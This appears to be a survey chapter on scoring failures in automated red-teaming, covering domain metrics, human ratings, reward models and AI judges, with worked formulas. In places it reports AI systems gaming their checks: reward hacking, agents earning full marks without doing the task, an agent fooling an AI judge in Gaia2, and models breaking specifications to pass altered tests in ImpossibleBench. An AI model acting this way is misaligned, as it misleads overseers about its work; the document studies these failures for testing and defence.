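# Scoring failures in automated red-teaming: domain metrics, human feedback and AI feedback

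## How an automated search for failures uses a reward

Red-teaming means deliberately looking for inputs that make a system fail, so that its makers learn of the failures before users or attackers do. *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) traces the name to the military, where a team posing as the enemy looks for weaknesses in a plan. In AI, the system is a model, such as an image classifier, a chatbot or a program that writes summaries. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) describes the usual exercise with generative AI as four steps. The organisers gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system, ask them to draw out undesirable behaviour, and then analyse the evidence to reduce that behaviour and test later models. Automated red-teaming uses software to draw out the undesirable behaviour.

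Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* that paying people to write test cases by hand is expensive, which limits the number and variety of cases. They instead had a language model write half a million opening questions for a 280-billion-parameter chatbot. A classifier flagged 3.7% of the chatbot's replies as offensive, which gave them 18,444 failures.

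Another reason is the number of things to try. In *Failures Are Fated, But Can Be Faded*, Sagar, Taparia and Senanayake (2024) varied the rotation, darkness and colour saturation of photographs, in 125 combinations. The photographs came from ImageNet-1K, which holds about a million, so trying every combination on every photograph would take about 125 million runs of the model. Testing one factor at a time takes fewer runs, but models often fail only when several factors coincide.

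Human testers are still useful alongside automated ones. Thirty-six percent of the questions that paid human adversaries wrote for an earlier dataset were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% of the machine-written questions. Perez and colleagues took this as a sign that people and software find different failures.

An automated search that cannot try everything uses the result of its last trial to choose what to try next. Each trial is given a number, called a reward, that measures how it went. The search looks for whatever the reward scores as a failure, even if a reasonable person would not consider it one.

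### The search loop

The model under test is the target model. The algorithm or model that picks inputs for it is the search policy, and whatever produces the reward is the scorer, which may be a formula, a person, a classifier or another AI system. Here a higher reward always means a worse failure of the target model. One turn of the loop goes like this:

1. The search policy chooses an input, or a change to an existing input, such as a darker photograph or a different word in a prompt.
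2. The target model runs on that input and produces an output.
3. The scorer turns the output into a reward.
4. The search policy updates, so that choices which earned high rewards become more likely, and the loop starts again.

The half-million questions came from a version without the update. It generated many cases, ran them and kept the ones the classifier flagged. When Perez and colleagues added the update, the share of replies flagged as offensive rose from 3.7% to over 40%. But 78% of the questions now contained the word "invisible", because the search policy had converged on asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible. A reward for failure alone does not encourage a search to find different failures. The researchers had already added a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, to prevent this kind of collapse, but the 40% figure comes from the weakest penalty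 they tried.

*Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (Liu, Kemik and colleagues, 2026) describes a search loop that keeps the scorer separate from the rest of the system. The loop tests guardrails, the filters that screen a language model's inputs and outputs, in financial services. Each round generates 12 attempts at each of 4 goals, so 50 rounds produce 2,400 attempts to score. The program that updates the search policy does not interact with the target model or the scorer; it only receives a batch of attempts with their scores. So the team can use a text match for one kind of failure and an AI model's grade for another without changing the learning procedure.

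*RoboMD* (2024) applies the same kind of search outside language, to find conditions under which robots fail to handle objects. On a larger scale, *GPT-Red* (2026) trains a dedicated red-teaming model and compares it with human red-teamers and with leading language models not trained for red-teaming.

### What counts as a failure

Sagar and colleagues give a definition broad enough to cover classifiers, summarisers and image generators. Let $y$ be the target model's output and $y_{\text{human}}$ the output that a person specifies as right. Let $m$ be a scoring function, and let $C$ stand for the "concepts", meaning the conditions that the search may vary, such as the darkness of a photograph or the profession named in a prompt. The model has failed under $C$ if

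$$\Delta\big(m(y_{\text{human}}),\, m(y) \mid C\big) > \epsilon,$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the two scores and $\epsilon$ is a threshold of zero or more.

Suppose the human-specified output scores 0.9, the model's output scores 0.4, and the threshold is 0.2. The gap of 0.5 exceeds the threshold, so the model has failed. An output scoring 0.75 would leave a gap of 0.15 and pass. If the threshold were raised to 0.6, the original output scoring 0.4 would also pass.

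The scorer's mistakes also change the gap. If $m$ wrongly gives the bad output 0.8 instead of 0.4, the gap shrinks to 0.1 and the search counts a real failure as acceptable, which is a miss. If $m$ gives 0.6 to an output that deserved 0.8, the gap grows to 0.3 and the search counts an acceptable output as a failure, which is a false alarm.

How well defined $y_{\text{human}}$ is depends on the task. For a photograph of a goldfish, it is the label "goldfish". For the prompt "a unique scientist in a corporate office", no single picture is correct, so Sagar and colleagues let $y_{\text{human}}$ stand for a mixture of expectations about image quality, gender bias and style. The formula is the same, but someone has to judge the image before the difference can be computed. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) deals with the case where the red team starts without a classifier for the unwanted behaviour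 and must first build one by interacting with the model.

A search learns faster from a graded reward than from a yes-or-no definition of failure. In the guardrail loop, an attempt counts as a break only if the response scores below 0.25 for compliance with policy, and the reward is 1 minus that score. Responses that score 0.4 and 0.9 both fail to count as breaks, but they earn rewards of 0.6 and 0.1, and this difference steers the search policy toward attempts like the first. When every attempt at a goal earns almost the same reward, Liu and colleagues drop the whole group from the update because the search policy can't learn anything from it.

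### Why the search heads for high rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial which actions bring reward. In the framework of Sagar and colleagues, a *state* is an image or a prompt drawn from a dataset, and an *action* is a change to it. The target model runs on the altered image or prompt, and the scorer returns the *reward*. Maximising only the next reward could miss a sequence of small changes that ends in a bad failure, so the program maximises the *expected return*. This is the average total of rewards from the current step on, with each later reward discounted by another factor of $\gamma$, which is between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in successive steps give a return of $1 + 0.9 \times 2 + 0.81 \times 3 = 5.23$.

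Write $Q^*(s,a)$ for the return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing well ever after. It satisfies

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\big],$$

that is, the reward now plus the discounted value of the best action $a'$ in the next state $s'$. For a small game a computer could keep these values in a table. Images and prompts are far too numerous for that, so Sagar and colleagues use a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of an action even in states it has not met before. They set the reward to rise with the probability of failure. A high estimated value therefore marks a change likely to make the target model fail, and the search favours such changes. Nothing else in the algorithm refers to failure. Put a different number in place of $R$ and the same network would pursue that instead.

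The framework keeps some randomness so that the search doesn't just repeat the best action it has found. The exploration parameter, which in a standard deep Q-network is the share of actions chosen at random, starts at 1.0 and falls only to 0.6. The search also runs at two scales. Macroscopic exploration jumps among all combinations of changes to find regions where the target model fails. Microscopic exploration starts from one known point and takes small fixed steps to find how much change makes the output go wrong.

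The learned search found many more failures than random selection did. Sagar and colleagues report 499 failures against 33 for AlexNet, an old and fairly inaccurate image classifier, 109 against 13 for the much better EfficientNet, and 85 against 31 for the image generator Stable Diffusion. These are failures according to the scorer, so they show that the network learned to raise its reward. The learned search also had lower entropy, meaning that it concentrated on fewer places. Sagar and colleagues interpret this as greater certainty about the discovery, which is fair, though a search that keeps returning to one weak spot will also produce a high count. The advantage does not seem to depend on this one algorithm. A follow-up, *LLM-Assisted Red Teaming of Diffusion Models* (Sagar, Taparia and Senanayake, 2024), keeps the same definition of failure and also uses two other reinforcement-learning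 methods.

### Three sources of reward

A domain metric is a score that a fixed rule computes from known facts about the task. For a classifier, the facts are the labels. For a summariser, they can be reference summaries, and the rule counts the words that the output shares with them. Perez and colleagues mention a few lines of code that check whether a reply contains a social security number. Once the labels or references exist, scoring an output takes almost no work, and the same output always gets the same score. However, the search cannot detect failures that the rule doesn't measure.

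Human feedback consists of people's ratings, labels or comparisons. It can measure qualities that nobody has a formula for. For example, Sagar and colleagues asked people to rate generated pictures for quality and for bias in gender, skin tone and race. They collected 1,000 ratings over 100 training episodes, which is manageable, but many searches need far more, and the cost grows with every trial. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues called direct human reward "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience.

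AI feedback is a score from an AI model that was not trained on human judgements of the failure in question. Sagar and colleagues also scored the same pictures with CLIP, a model that places text and images in a common space, so the distance between a picture and its prompt measures how badly they match. In the follow-up they instead used GPT-4o as an AI judge, a language or vision-language model instructed to grade outputs. Judges often work from a rubric, a written list of criteria. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) had one language model write the rubric for each goal and another apply it, so a person supplied only the goal.

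The rule of thumb behind these choices is to measure what can be measured, ask people when the quality is abstract, and use AI when people cost too much. Each part of this rule could be wrong. Measuring works only if the measurement tracks the failure that matters, which is more obvious for a goldfish label than for a good summary. Asking people works only if they can judge the quality. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) found while labelling chatbot replies that an annotator may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country because it sounds plausible.

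The case for AI as a cheap substitute for human raters assumes that it gives roughly the answers people would. Sagar and colleagues report that their search learned similar policies from human ratings and from CLIP. This is encouraging, but the result comes from one image generator and 27 combinations of words, and two scorers can lead a search to the same combinations even if both score them wrongly. In the follow-up, they argue that models trained on large datasets "should provide more reliable and balanced performance", which is an expectation, not a measurement. Liu and colleagues reviewed a set of cases by hand and confirmed that their AI judge, Opus 4.8, had counted policy violations that had not happened. They chose those cases as a challenge set, so the review shows that such errors occur but not how often.

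### Where people come in

"Human feedback" can also mean quite different ways of involving people in a search. In the image experiment, a person rated the picture, and the search policy learned from that rating as its reward. A careless rating therefore directly distorts the policy's update, and the search can go no faster than the raters.

Christiano and colleagues trained a neural network to predict which behaviour people would prefer. It learned from contractors' comparisons of pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, showing a simulated robot or a video game. The network then supplied the rewards for the program being trained. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the program's interactions, which took between half an hour and five hours per task. Such a network is a learned reward model. It allows a small amount of human feedback to guide scoring across many cases, but its predictions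 can be wrong for cases that no person has looked at. A search can raise its reward by exploiting those errors, which researchers call reward hacking.

People may also step in after the search ends. Sagar and colleagues present the failures as a map, and a person picks out the ones that matter for the intended use. Engineers then retrain the target model to reduce them. Their example is a self-driving car whose object detector fails equally in snow and in rain. If the car will drive in a tropical city, the reviewer can ignore the failures in snow. In practice, the reviewer makes one to four such judgements. They warn against confusing this step with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which aims to learn a reward function. The warning is useful because their own image experiment includes both the 1,000 ratings during the search and the handful of choices afterwards. A reviewer at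 the end can throw out false alarms but probably won't see the misses, because the search gave them low rewards and is unlikely to have put them on the map as failures.

### The scorer that guides and the scorer that reports

After a search, researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of trials that a scorer counts as failures of the target model. This scorer doesn't have to be the one that supplied the reward, and there is a good reason to use a different one. Training pushes the search policy towards inputs that the reward scorer rates highly, including any it rates highly by mistake. A success rate calculated with the same scorer would count those mistakes as successful attacks.

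Perez and colleagues used the same classifier to reward the search and to count the failures it found. This matters less for the first half-million questions, which were generated before any reward was applied. The figure of over 40% is harder to interpret, because it comes from the same classifier whose scores the search had been trained to raise. The researchers knew that classifiers of harmful text make errors, and advised using flagged replies only as candidates for people or other classifiers to check where false alarms are common.

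*HarmBench* (2024), a standard test for automated red-teaming, supplies one classifier to guide the search and another for the final count. It warns that earlier methods that used a single classifier for both could overfit the test. The guiding classifier agrees with human labels 88.6% of the time and the reporting classifier 93.2%. They start from different base models, but the guiding classifier was trained on half of the reporting classifier's training data, so they may well make some of the same errors.

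Padmakumar and colleagues go further for part of their evaluation by using detectors that played no part in training. During training, the reward came from a judge with a rubric. For goals the red-teaming model had seen in training, a larger judge did the final count, again with machine-written rubrics, so a badly written rubric could mislead both judges. For new goals, they used the detectors of garak, an open-source tool for finding weaknesses in language models. The trained model also beat the untrained one on these new goals, and this result is more convincing.

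A separate scorer still has to be accurate. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 66 report an attack success rate. For judging, the papers use classifiers (39 papers), AI judges (35), a search for refusal phrases (14) and human annotators (13), and some use several of these. Wan and colleagues then ran eight automated scorers over the same 1,040 replies from two chatbots. Their human annotator counted 4.2% of one chatbot's replies and 5.0% of the other's as successful attacks, while the automated scorers' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%.

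## Measurements from domain knowledge: image classification and rule-based checks

Image classification is the simplest case of a domain metric because every photograph in a labelled dataset has an agreed answer. This makes the flaws in its reward easy to work out.

Sagar and colleagues tested three classifiers that others had trained on ImageNet. AlexNet labels 56.5% of ordinary test photographs correctly, ResNet50 80.9% and EfficientNetV2 Large 85.8%. The search policy could rotate a photograph in steps of 5 degrees, darken it in steps of 0.1 and change its colour saturation in steps of 0.05. Each change has five levels, which gives the 125 combinations. If the lowest level leaves the photograph unchanged, the largest rotation is 20 degrees. The scorer compares the classifier's label for the altered photograph with the dataset's label.

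### The reward formula

For each photograph, the classifier gives every one of its 1,000 classes a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1. The class with the largest number is its answer, and that number, called *score* in the formula, is its confidence. The reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} K \cdot \ln\left(\dfrac{\text{score}}{1-\text{score}+\text{const}}\right) & \text{if the label is wrong,} \\ -1 & \text{if the label is right.} \end{cases}$$

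$K$ sets the scale, and *const* is a small number that prevents division by zero when the confidence reaches 1. Without *const*, the expression is the logarithm of the odds that the classifier assigns to its own answer. Sagar and colleagues adapted the expression from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning comparison results into scores.

A wrong label with confidence 0.9 earns $K \ln 9$, or about $2.2K$. At confidence 0.5 the reward is 0, and at 0.3 it is about $-0.85K$, so the formula favours confident errors. There is a good argument for this, since a system that acts only on confident answers would filter out the other errors anyway. But if $K$ is above about 1.2, an error at confidence 0.3 earns less than the −1 given for a correct answer, and the search learns to avoid some real failures. At confidence 0.1, which is possible with 1,000 classes, this happens once $K$ exceeds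 0.46.

Sagar and colleagues do not report $K$, but the reward for microscopic exploration, the small-step version of the search, gives a hint. To favour small changes, it subtracts a penalty for each step:

$$R_{\text{micro}} = R - 5 \times \text{steps}.$$

They chose the penalty of 5 by training the search on ResNet with several penalty values. When the penalty exceeded the rest of the reward, the total reward became negative and the search needed more steps, not fewer. After a single step, an error at confidence 0.9 gets a reward of $2.2K - 5$, which is positive only if $K$ is above about 2.3. So $K$ was probably well over 1.2, and the search probably ranked some errors below correct answers.

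The other half of the formula loses information too. Every right label scores −1, whether the classifier's confidence was 0.99 or 0.4, so the score doesn't show when the search is getting close to a failure. Cross-entropy, which Sagar and colleagues mention as another possible measure of failure, would show this. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, so it rises as that probability falls. It is about 0.1 when the probability is 0.9, about 0.9 when it is 0.4, and about 4.6 when it is 0.01.

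The reward and the number of failures can also move in opposite directions. After Sagar and colleagues retrained AlexNet's final layer on the worst combination, the search found fewer failures, but its total reward went up. They attribute this to AlexNet's low accuracy, which leaves it with failures everywhere. Under the reward formula, the total could also have gone up because the remaining errors were more confident.

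Anyone with the formula and a calculator can find these problems in a fixed rule, whereas a rater's impression or a neural network's score is much harder to inspect. The rule is also fast. A thousand trials of AlexNet with random search took 10.3 seconds, including the time to run the classifier.

### Failure counts and entropy

Sagar and colleagues compared the learned search with five baselines. The first was random search. Three "greedy" baselines made a choice more likely after it produced a failure, each by a different amount. The fifth, called "threshold", repeated one choice until five trials in a row produced no failure.

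| Classifier | Accuracy on unaltered images | Failures, baselines | Failures, learned search | Entropy, baselines | Entropy, learned search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 33–44 | 499 | 6.91–6.94 | 5.69 |
| ResNet50 | 80.9% | 18–22 | 153 | 6.79–6.86 | 5.88 |
| EfficientNetV2 Large | 85.8% | 11–22 | 109 | 6.79–6.89 | 5.99 |

The learned search found at least eleven times as many failures as any baseline for AlexNet, seven times as many for ResNet and about five times as many for EfficientNet. It took between 1.4 and 1.9 times as long as random search, a small increase relative to the gain in failures found, if the counts are comparable.

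The baselines are probably not a fair comparison, because they chose among ImageNet classes, such as goldfish or vulture, while the learned search chose among rotations, darkness levels and saturations. A greedy baseline could learn that vultures are hard to classify but not that dark pictures are. A fairer baseline would keep a running failure rate for each of the 125 combinations of alterations and favour those with the highest rates. Without such a baseline, the experiment can't separate the benefit of deep reinforcement learning from the benefit of choosing the alteration.

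The counts are also hard to reconcile with the classifiers' ordinary accuracy. Given 1,000 unaltered test photographs, AlexNet should get about 435 wrong, ResNet 191 and EfficientNet 142. Sagar and colleagues do not report how many trials produced the counts, though their timing comparison uses 1,000 steps. If the counts also come from 1,000 steps, the learned search found only slightly more failures on AlexNet than unaltered photographs would produce, and fewer on the other two. The baselines' 33 to 44 failures for AlexNet would be about a tenth of the expected number or less. The photographs may have come from the classifiers' training data, on which they make fewer errors, or the counts may exclude some wrong labels. Either way, the ratio of 499 to 33 doesn't measure how much better the search is at finding failures.

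Entropy measures how evenly a search spreads its choices. A search that uses all 125 combinations equally has an entropy of $\log_2 125 = 6.97$ bits, and the baselines come close to that. These figures must cover everything the search tried, because the 33 failures alone would have an entropy of at most $\log_2 33 = 5.0$ bits. They therefore show little about how varied the failures were.

The AlexNet search did not collapse onto one combination. Its entropy of 5.69 bits is what about 52 combinations in equal use would give. At that entropy, a single combination can have taken at most 31% of the trials, and only if the rest were spread evenly. The low entropy could still mean that the search found one failure many times, because several neighbouring combinations may expose the same weakness. If a classifier fails on dark pictures, it will fail at several rotations and saturations, and an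 engineer would call this one problem. In the microscopic runs, the search mostly used high darkness with little rotation or change in saturation, so darkness may account for many of the failures.

*RoboMD*, a later paper from the same laboratory, treats entropy differently. It compares three learning algorithms on 21 changes to a robot's surroundings and favors the one with the highest entropy because that algorithm explored more widely. Its reward also subtracts 5 points for each consecutive repeat of the same change. Encouraging variety makes more sense for red-teaming, because finding a failure again is worth less than finding it the first time.

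With only 125 combinations, a search may not be necessary. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018) instead uses a fixed grid of 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and fog, at five severities each, on the ImageNet validation images. At the speeds Sagar and colleagues report, testing all 125 combinations on 1,000 photographs would take AlexNet about 21 minutes and EfficientNet about 10 hours, and would give a failure rate for every combination, including the safe ones. The case for a search is stronger in their larger test with 15,625 actions, where testing every action on as many photographs would take EfficientNet about 52 days.

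### Labels on altered images

All these counts assume the label is still correct after the image is altered. A handwritten 6 turned upside down is a 9, so a classifier that outputs "9" has not failed. *MNIST-C* (2019), a benchmark of distorted handwritten digits, therefore requires that people still see the same digit after each of its 15 distortions.

The direct way to check whether a transformed image is still a valid test is to ask people. In *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025), a transformed image counts as valid only if people give it the same label as the original. For photographs of power facilities, the labellers could reject pictures with blur, unnatural light or invented objects, but they lacked the expertise to tell whether a cracked insulator still showed its crack. If the transformation removed the crack, a detector that reports no crack is right.

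How often labels change depends on the alteration. *INFACT* (2026), a benchmark of questions about videos, audits alterations that should leave the correct answer unchanged. After the simple alterations, people found at least 98.5% of the questions still answerable, and at least 99.5% of those kept their original answer. For adversarial captions, the figures were 94.0% and 94.5%, so about 11% of the questions either could no longer be answered or had a different correct answer.

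A small share of invalid cases can produce a much larger share of the recorded failures. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 altered images no longer match their labels, and that all 10 are recorded as classifier failures. If the classifier also fails on 5% of the other 990, or about 50, then one in six recorded failures is a false alarm. A search makes this worse because it learns to repeat whatever alteration produced the mismatch. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) deliberately uses rotation, shear and similar changes to create images whose labels are ambiguous.

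Rotating a photograph of a goldfish by up to 20 degrees will rarely change its correct label, so this is probably a small problem for Sagar and colleagues, although they report no human check of the altered photographs. The original labels are a bigger worry. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) collected new human labels for the validation images and found that the original labels were no longer the best predictors of the new ones. Recent classifiers had also improved much less when measured against the new labels than against the original ones.

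Because the reward formula favours confident errors, it steers the search toward mislabelled images. If a dataset labels a photograph incorrectly and a good classifier gives the true answer with confidence 0.95, the reward is about $2.9K$, higher than for most real errors. Images too dark for anyone to recognise are less of a problem, provided the classifier's confidence drops with visibility.

### Stress testing of aircraft, cars and robots

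Engineers had already used reinforcement learning to search for failures in simulated machines. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) applied it to a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system, looking for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a near mid-air collision, without knowledge of the system's inner workings. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to self-driving cars.

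Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, define a reward for a search that looks for failures in a car approaching a crosswalk. The search controls how the pedestrians move and how much noise disturbs the car's sensors. It receives 0 for a failure, such as a collision, and $-10{,}000 - 1{,}000 \times d$ if the trial runs out of time without one, where $d$ is the distance between the car and the pedestrian. Each step also adds a penalty, which is larger if the pedestrian's movement or the sensor noise is unusual.

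This reward avoids two weaknesses of the ImageNet formula. It rises as the search gets closer to a failure, from −15,000 for a near miss at 5 metres to −12,000 for one at 2 metres. It also penalises unusual events, which steers the search towards failures that might happen on a real road, whereas the ImageNet reward has no term for how common a dark, tilted photograph is.

Even so, the search found irrelevant failures. In a test with two cars and two pedestrians, it returned 25 failures, and in all of them the lead car had stopped well before the crosswalk and a pedestrian moved too close to it. The rule had measured the distance correctly each time, but no driver could have prevented these cases, so filtering out irrelevant failures afterwards would have left none.

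Corso and colleagues added more domain knowledge to the reward in two separate experiments. In the first, a crash counted only if the car had broken a formal set of driving rules for more than a chosen share of the trial. Every crash the search then found involved some improper driving, and in most, the car drove improperly more than a quarter of the time. In the second, the reward included a bonus for failures whose paths differed from those already found. The 25 failures now included 4 in which a car came too close to a pedestrian by braking too little and 6 in which one car followed another too closely. Pedestrians still caused the other 15. Corso and colleagues warn that the values the driving rules use for reaction time, acceleration and braking affect which failures the search discovers.

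Physical robots are slow and expensive to test, so *RoboMD* mostly searches for failures without them. For each new condition, it finds the most similar earlier run with a known result and assumes the same result, so the reward is a guess. On 21 changes that were not in its training data, its predictions were right between 61% and 80% of the time, depending on the task. Retraining a simulated robot on the failures it ranked highest still raised the robot's accuracy from 67.9% to 92.8%, compared with 85.5% after retraining on all known failures.

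Measuring task success requires deciding how to detect it. In *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, Bedi (2026) had a simulated two-armed robot transfer a cube or insert a peg while he varied the objects' positions and friction. For each task, he kept 500 episodes that passed a check using only data from the robot's joints, then looked up the true results in the simulator. The robot had failed in 47.6% of the cube episodes and 31.8% of the peg episodes.

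A search rewarded by the joint check would have missed all of those failures. A second detector used three measurements from the final camera image, the object's horizontal position, vertical position and size, and caught 99% of the hidden cube failures and 94% of the hidden peg failures. The exact percentages depend on two simulated tasks, one scripted controller and a loose check, but the remedy is more general. A check for whether the peg is in the socket should measure the peg itself.

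### Exact checks on language models and agents

For text, the simplest rule is a string match, which looks for a particular sequence of characters in the output. An n-gram match looks for any *n* consecutive words that the output shares with a reference text. It can catch copied passages but misses paraphrases. BLEU, a machine-translation score that Sagar and colleagues apply to summaries, also counts shared n-grams. Detectors, like those in garak, are small programs that each look for signs of one kind of failure. Some check for listed phrases, such as common refusals, and others run a trained classifier, which can make errors of its own.

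A program can inspect what an agent (a language model that acts through tools such as a browser) has changed outside the conversation. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026), a language model writes tasks for copies of websites, and for each task it writes a program that checks the final state. The program first simulates the task to make sure it is possible, and later returns yes or no. The reward is for success, so a red team would reverse it. One check requires the text "Reed-Hill Apartments". The check is exact, but a string match would accept both "I booked a visit to Reed-Hill Apartments" and "I could not find Reed-Hill Apartments". The designer has to match the string in a place where it can only appear if the agent did the work.

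Unit tests, short programs that check whether code gives the expected results, are the most common exact check on code. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) used them in *ImpossibleBench* to measure how often models break their instructions in order to pass. They altered the tests in programming tasks to contradict the written specification. For example, the specification describes a function that recognises prime numbers, but the test passes only if the function rejects 7. They told the models to put the specification first, so any pass is a violation and nobody needs to judge the model's intentions.

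GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks with one altered value in SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, and 54% of those with two contradictory tests. In LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter programming problems, it passed only 2.9% of the tasks with one altered value. On the LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, stricter instructions cut its pass rate from 92% to 1%. Even with an exact scorer, the count can differ greatly between set-ups.

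The rule needed checking because a language model had written the altered tests. A valid alteration should reject both the known correct repair and an empty one that changes nothing. In the SWE-bench tasks, 8.8% of the one-value alterations and 3.4% of the contradictory ones accepted one of these repairs, and Zhong and colleagues removed them. They could not run this check on LiveCodeBench, which lacks standard solutions, so some false alarms may remain there. The exact rule still detected violations much better than AI models that monitored for the same kinds of violation. The models caught 86–89% on the LiveCodeBench tasks and only 42–65% on the SWE-bench tasks.

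Exact checks can be hard to learn from as rewards because they give only a yes or no, and early on almost every attempt may fail. *David vs. Goliath* (2026) gives a red-teaming program 1 point for success only if the environment confirms that the target agent made a specified tool call or leaked a specified string. Because this is rare at first, an AI judge adds up to 1 point for a coherent strategy. Before penalties, a failed attempt with the judge's full point can therefore get the same reward as a confirmed success with none. The success rate is still measured exactly, but the training reward depends partly on the AI judge's assessment.

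More often, a rule fails because it doesn't measure exactly what its author wanted. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports that agents can earn full marks from programmatic checks without completing the intended task. A red team relying on such a check would miss these failures because the check records them as successes. Stronger agents are likely to find more ways to exploit these checks, so a check that worked for last year's models may not work for the next ones.

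One response is to apply exact rules only where they make sense. The checker in *ARE* (2025), a platform for testing agents, compares an agent's actions with a known correct sequence. It first counts the calls to each tool, then compares the details of each action in order. A "hard" check requires some details to match exactly, while a "soft" check uses an AI judge to decide whether free text, such as the body of an email, is equivalent. The soft check avoids failing an agent over harmless differences in wording, but it is less reliable. When *Gaia2* (2026) used the checker as a reward, an agent learned to write text that confused the AI judge into accepting wrong actions. Adding a style check stopped this.

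Developers can also test a checker before relying on it. *Gaia2* does this by altering action sequences known to be correct, so that some stay correct and others become wrong. A checker that rejects the correct ones would raise false alarms about the agent, and one that accepts the wrong ones would miss real failures. This test covers only errors that someone thought to include. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* instead has AI models search for gaps in a check, repair them and test the repairs. It reports that weaker models such as GPT-5.6-Luna used this method to make it harder for stronger agents to cheat in three sets of environments.

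## Rewards learned from human judgements

A string match can find listed insults in a chatbot's replies, but a reply can be insulting without containing any of them. Nobody has a formula for insults, social bias or obvious falsehood, though people easily recognise clear cases. To search for such failures, a red team has to collect human judgements and turn them into numbers.

People can assign an output to a category, such as "offensive" or "not offensive", rate it on a scale, or compare it with another output. Usually a model learns from these judgements and then does the scoring.

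### Labels and ratings

Category labels train a classifier, which gives each new output a probability $p$ of being a failure. Perez and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter language model on conversations in which people had tried to provoke chatbots. Their classifier took the conversation so far into account, because classifiers that ignored it were inaccurate. The reward was

$$R = -\ln(1-p),$$

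which is 0.7 at a probability of 0.5, 2.3 at 0.9 and 4.6 at 0.99. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore adds as much reward as going from 0 to 0.9. This steers the search towards replies that the classifier is almost certain about, which is useful only if the classifier is usually right when it is certain.

A person's rating can serve directly as the reward, as when Sagar and colleagues asked people to score generated images. But people don't use scales consistently. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, observed that people generally do poorly at training programs with numerical rewards, partly because they adjust the numbers to the program's current behaviour. For example, a rater might give a mild insult 3 out of 4 on the first day, then give a similar one 1 after reading a hundred vile replies. The search would then treat the later insult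 as a lesser failure.

### Comparisons and the Bradley–Terry model

In a comparison, the rater only has to choose between two outputs, so there is no scale to drift. The Bradley–Terry model turns these choices into scores. It assumes that each output has a score $r$ and that the chance of people preferring output $a$ to output $b$ depends only on the difference:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

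If the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5. If $a$ scores 1.2 more than $b$, the probability is $1/(1+e^{-1.2})$, or about 0.77. The log-odds in the image-classification reward reverse this calculation, recovering 1.2 from 0.77. However, that experiment doesn't involve comparing two outputs.

The scores come from a learned reward model. In the standard design, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, this is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for the whole text. Training minimises

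$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

averaged over all the pairs that people have compared. If the model scores the chosen output 1.2 higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.26. If it scores the chosen output 1.2 lower, the loss is 1.46. The size of the correction equals the probability that the model gave to the wrong choice, which is 0.23 in the first case and 0.77 in the second, so mistakes change the model most.

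Developers usually train reward models to recognise good outputs, but a red team looks for bad ones. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, had 324 crowdworkers try to make a chatbot misbehave. At each turn, the worker saw two replies and chose the more harmful one. The researchers used these choices to train a reward model that gives more harmful replies a lower harmlessness score, $r$. A search for failures therefore has to use $R = -r$ as its reward. If reply $a$ scores 0.5 and reply $b$ scores −0.7, the model predicts that people prefer $a$ 77% of the time, and the search receives −0.5 for $a$ and 0.7 for $b$.

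Reversing the sign of a harmlessness score also reverses anything else the score measures. Ganguli and colleagues trained their harmlessness model to predict helpfulness too, because a chatbot can be harmless by refusing to help. A search rewarded with the negative of that model's score could therefore earn a high reward by finding questions that the chatbot answers unhelpfully but harmlessly.

A less obvious problem affects any search that chooses among prompts. In the usual data, people compare two replies to the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, proves that such data do not determine how scores compare between prompts. Let $c(x)$ be any amount that depends only on the prompt $x$. Adding it to the scores of both replies changes nothing, since

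$$\big(r(x,a) + c(x)\big) - \big(r(x,b) + c(x)\big) = r(x,a) - r(x,b).$$

If a search gets a reward of 2 for the reply to one prompt and 1 for the reply to another, it will favour the first prompt. But a reward model that raised every reward for the second prompt by 3 would fit the human comparisons equally well and make the search favour the second prompt instead. For the same reason, the comparisons cannot give meaning to a fixed threshold for "failure".

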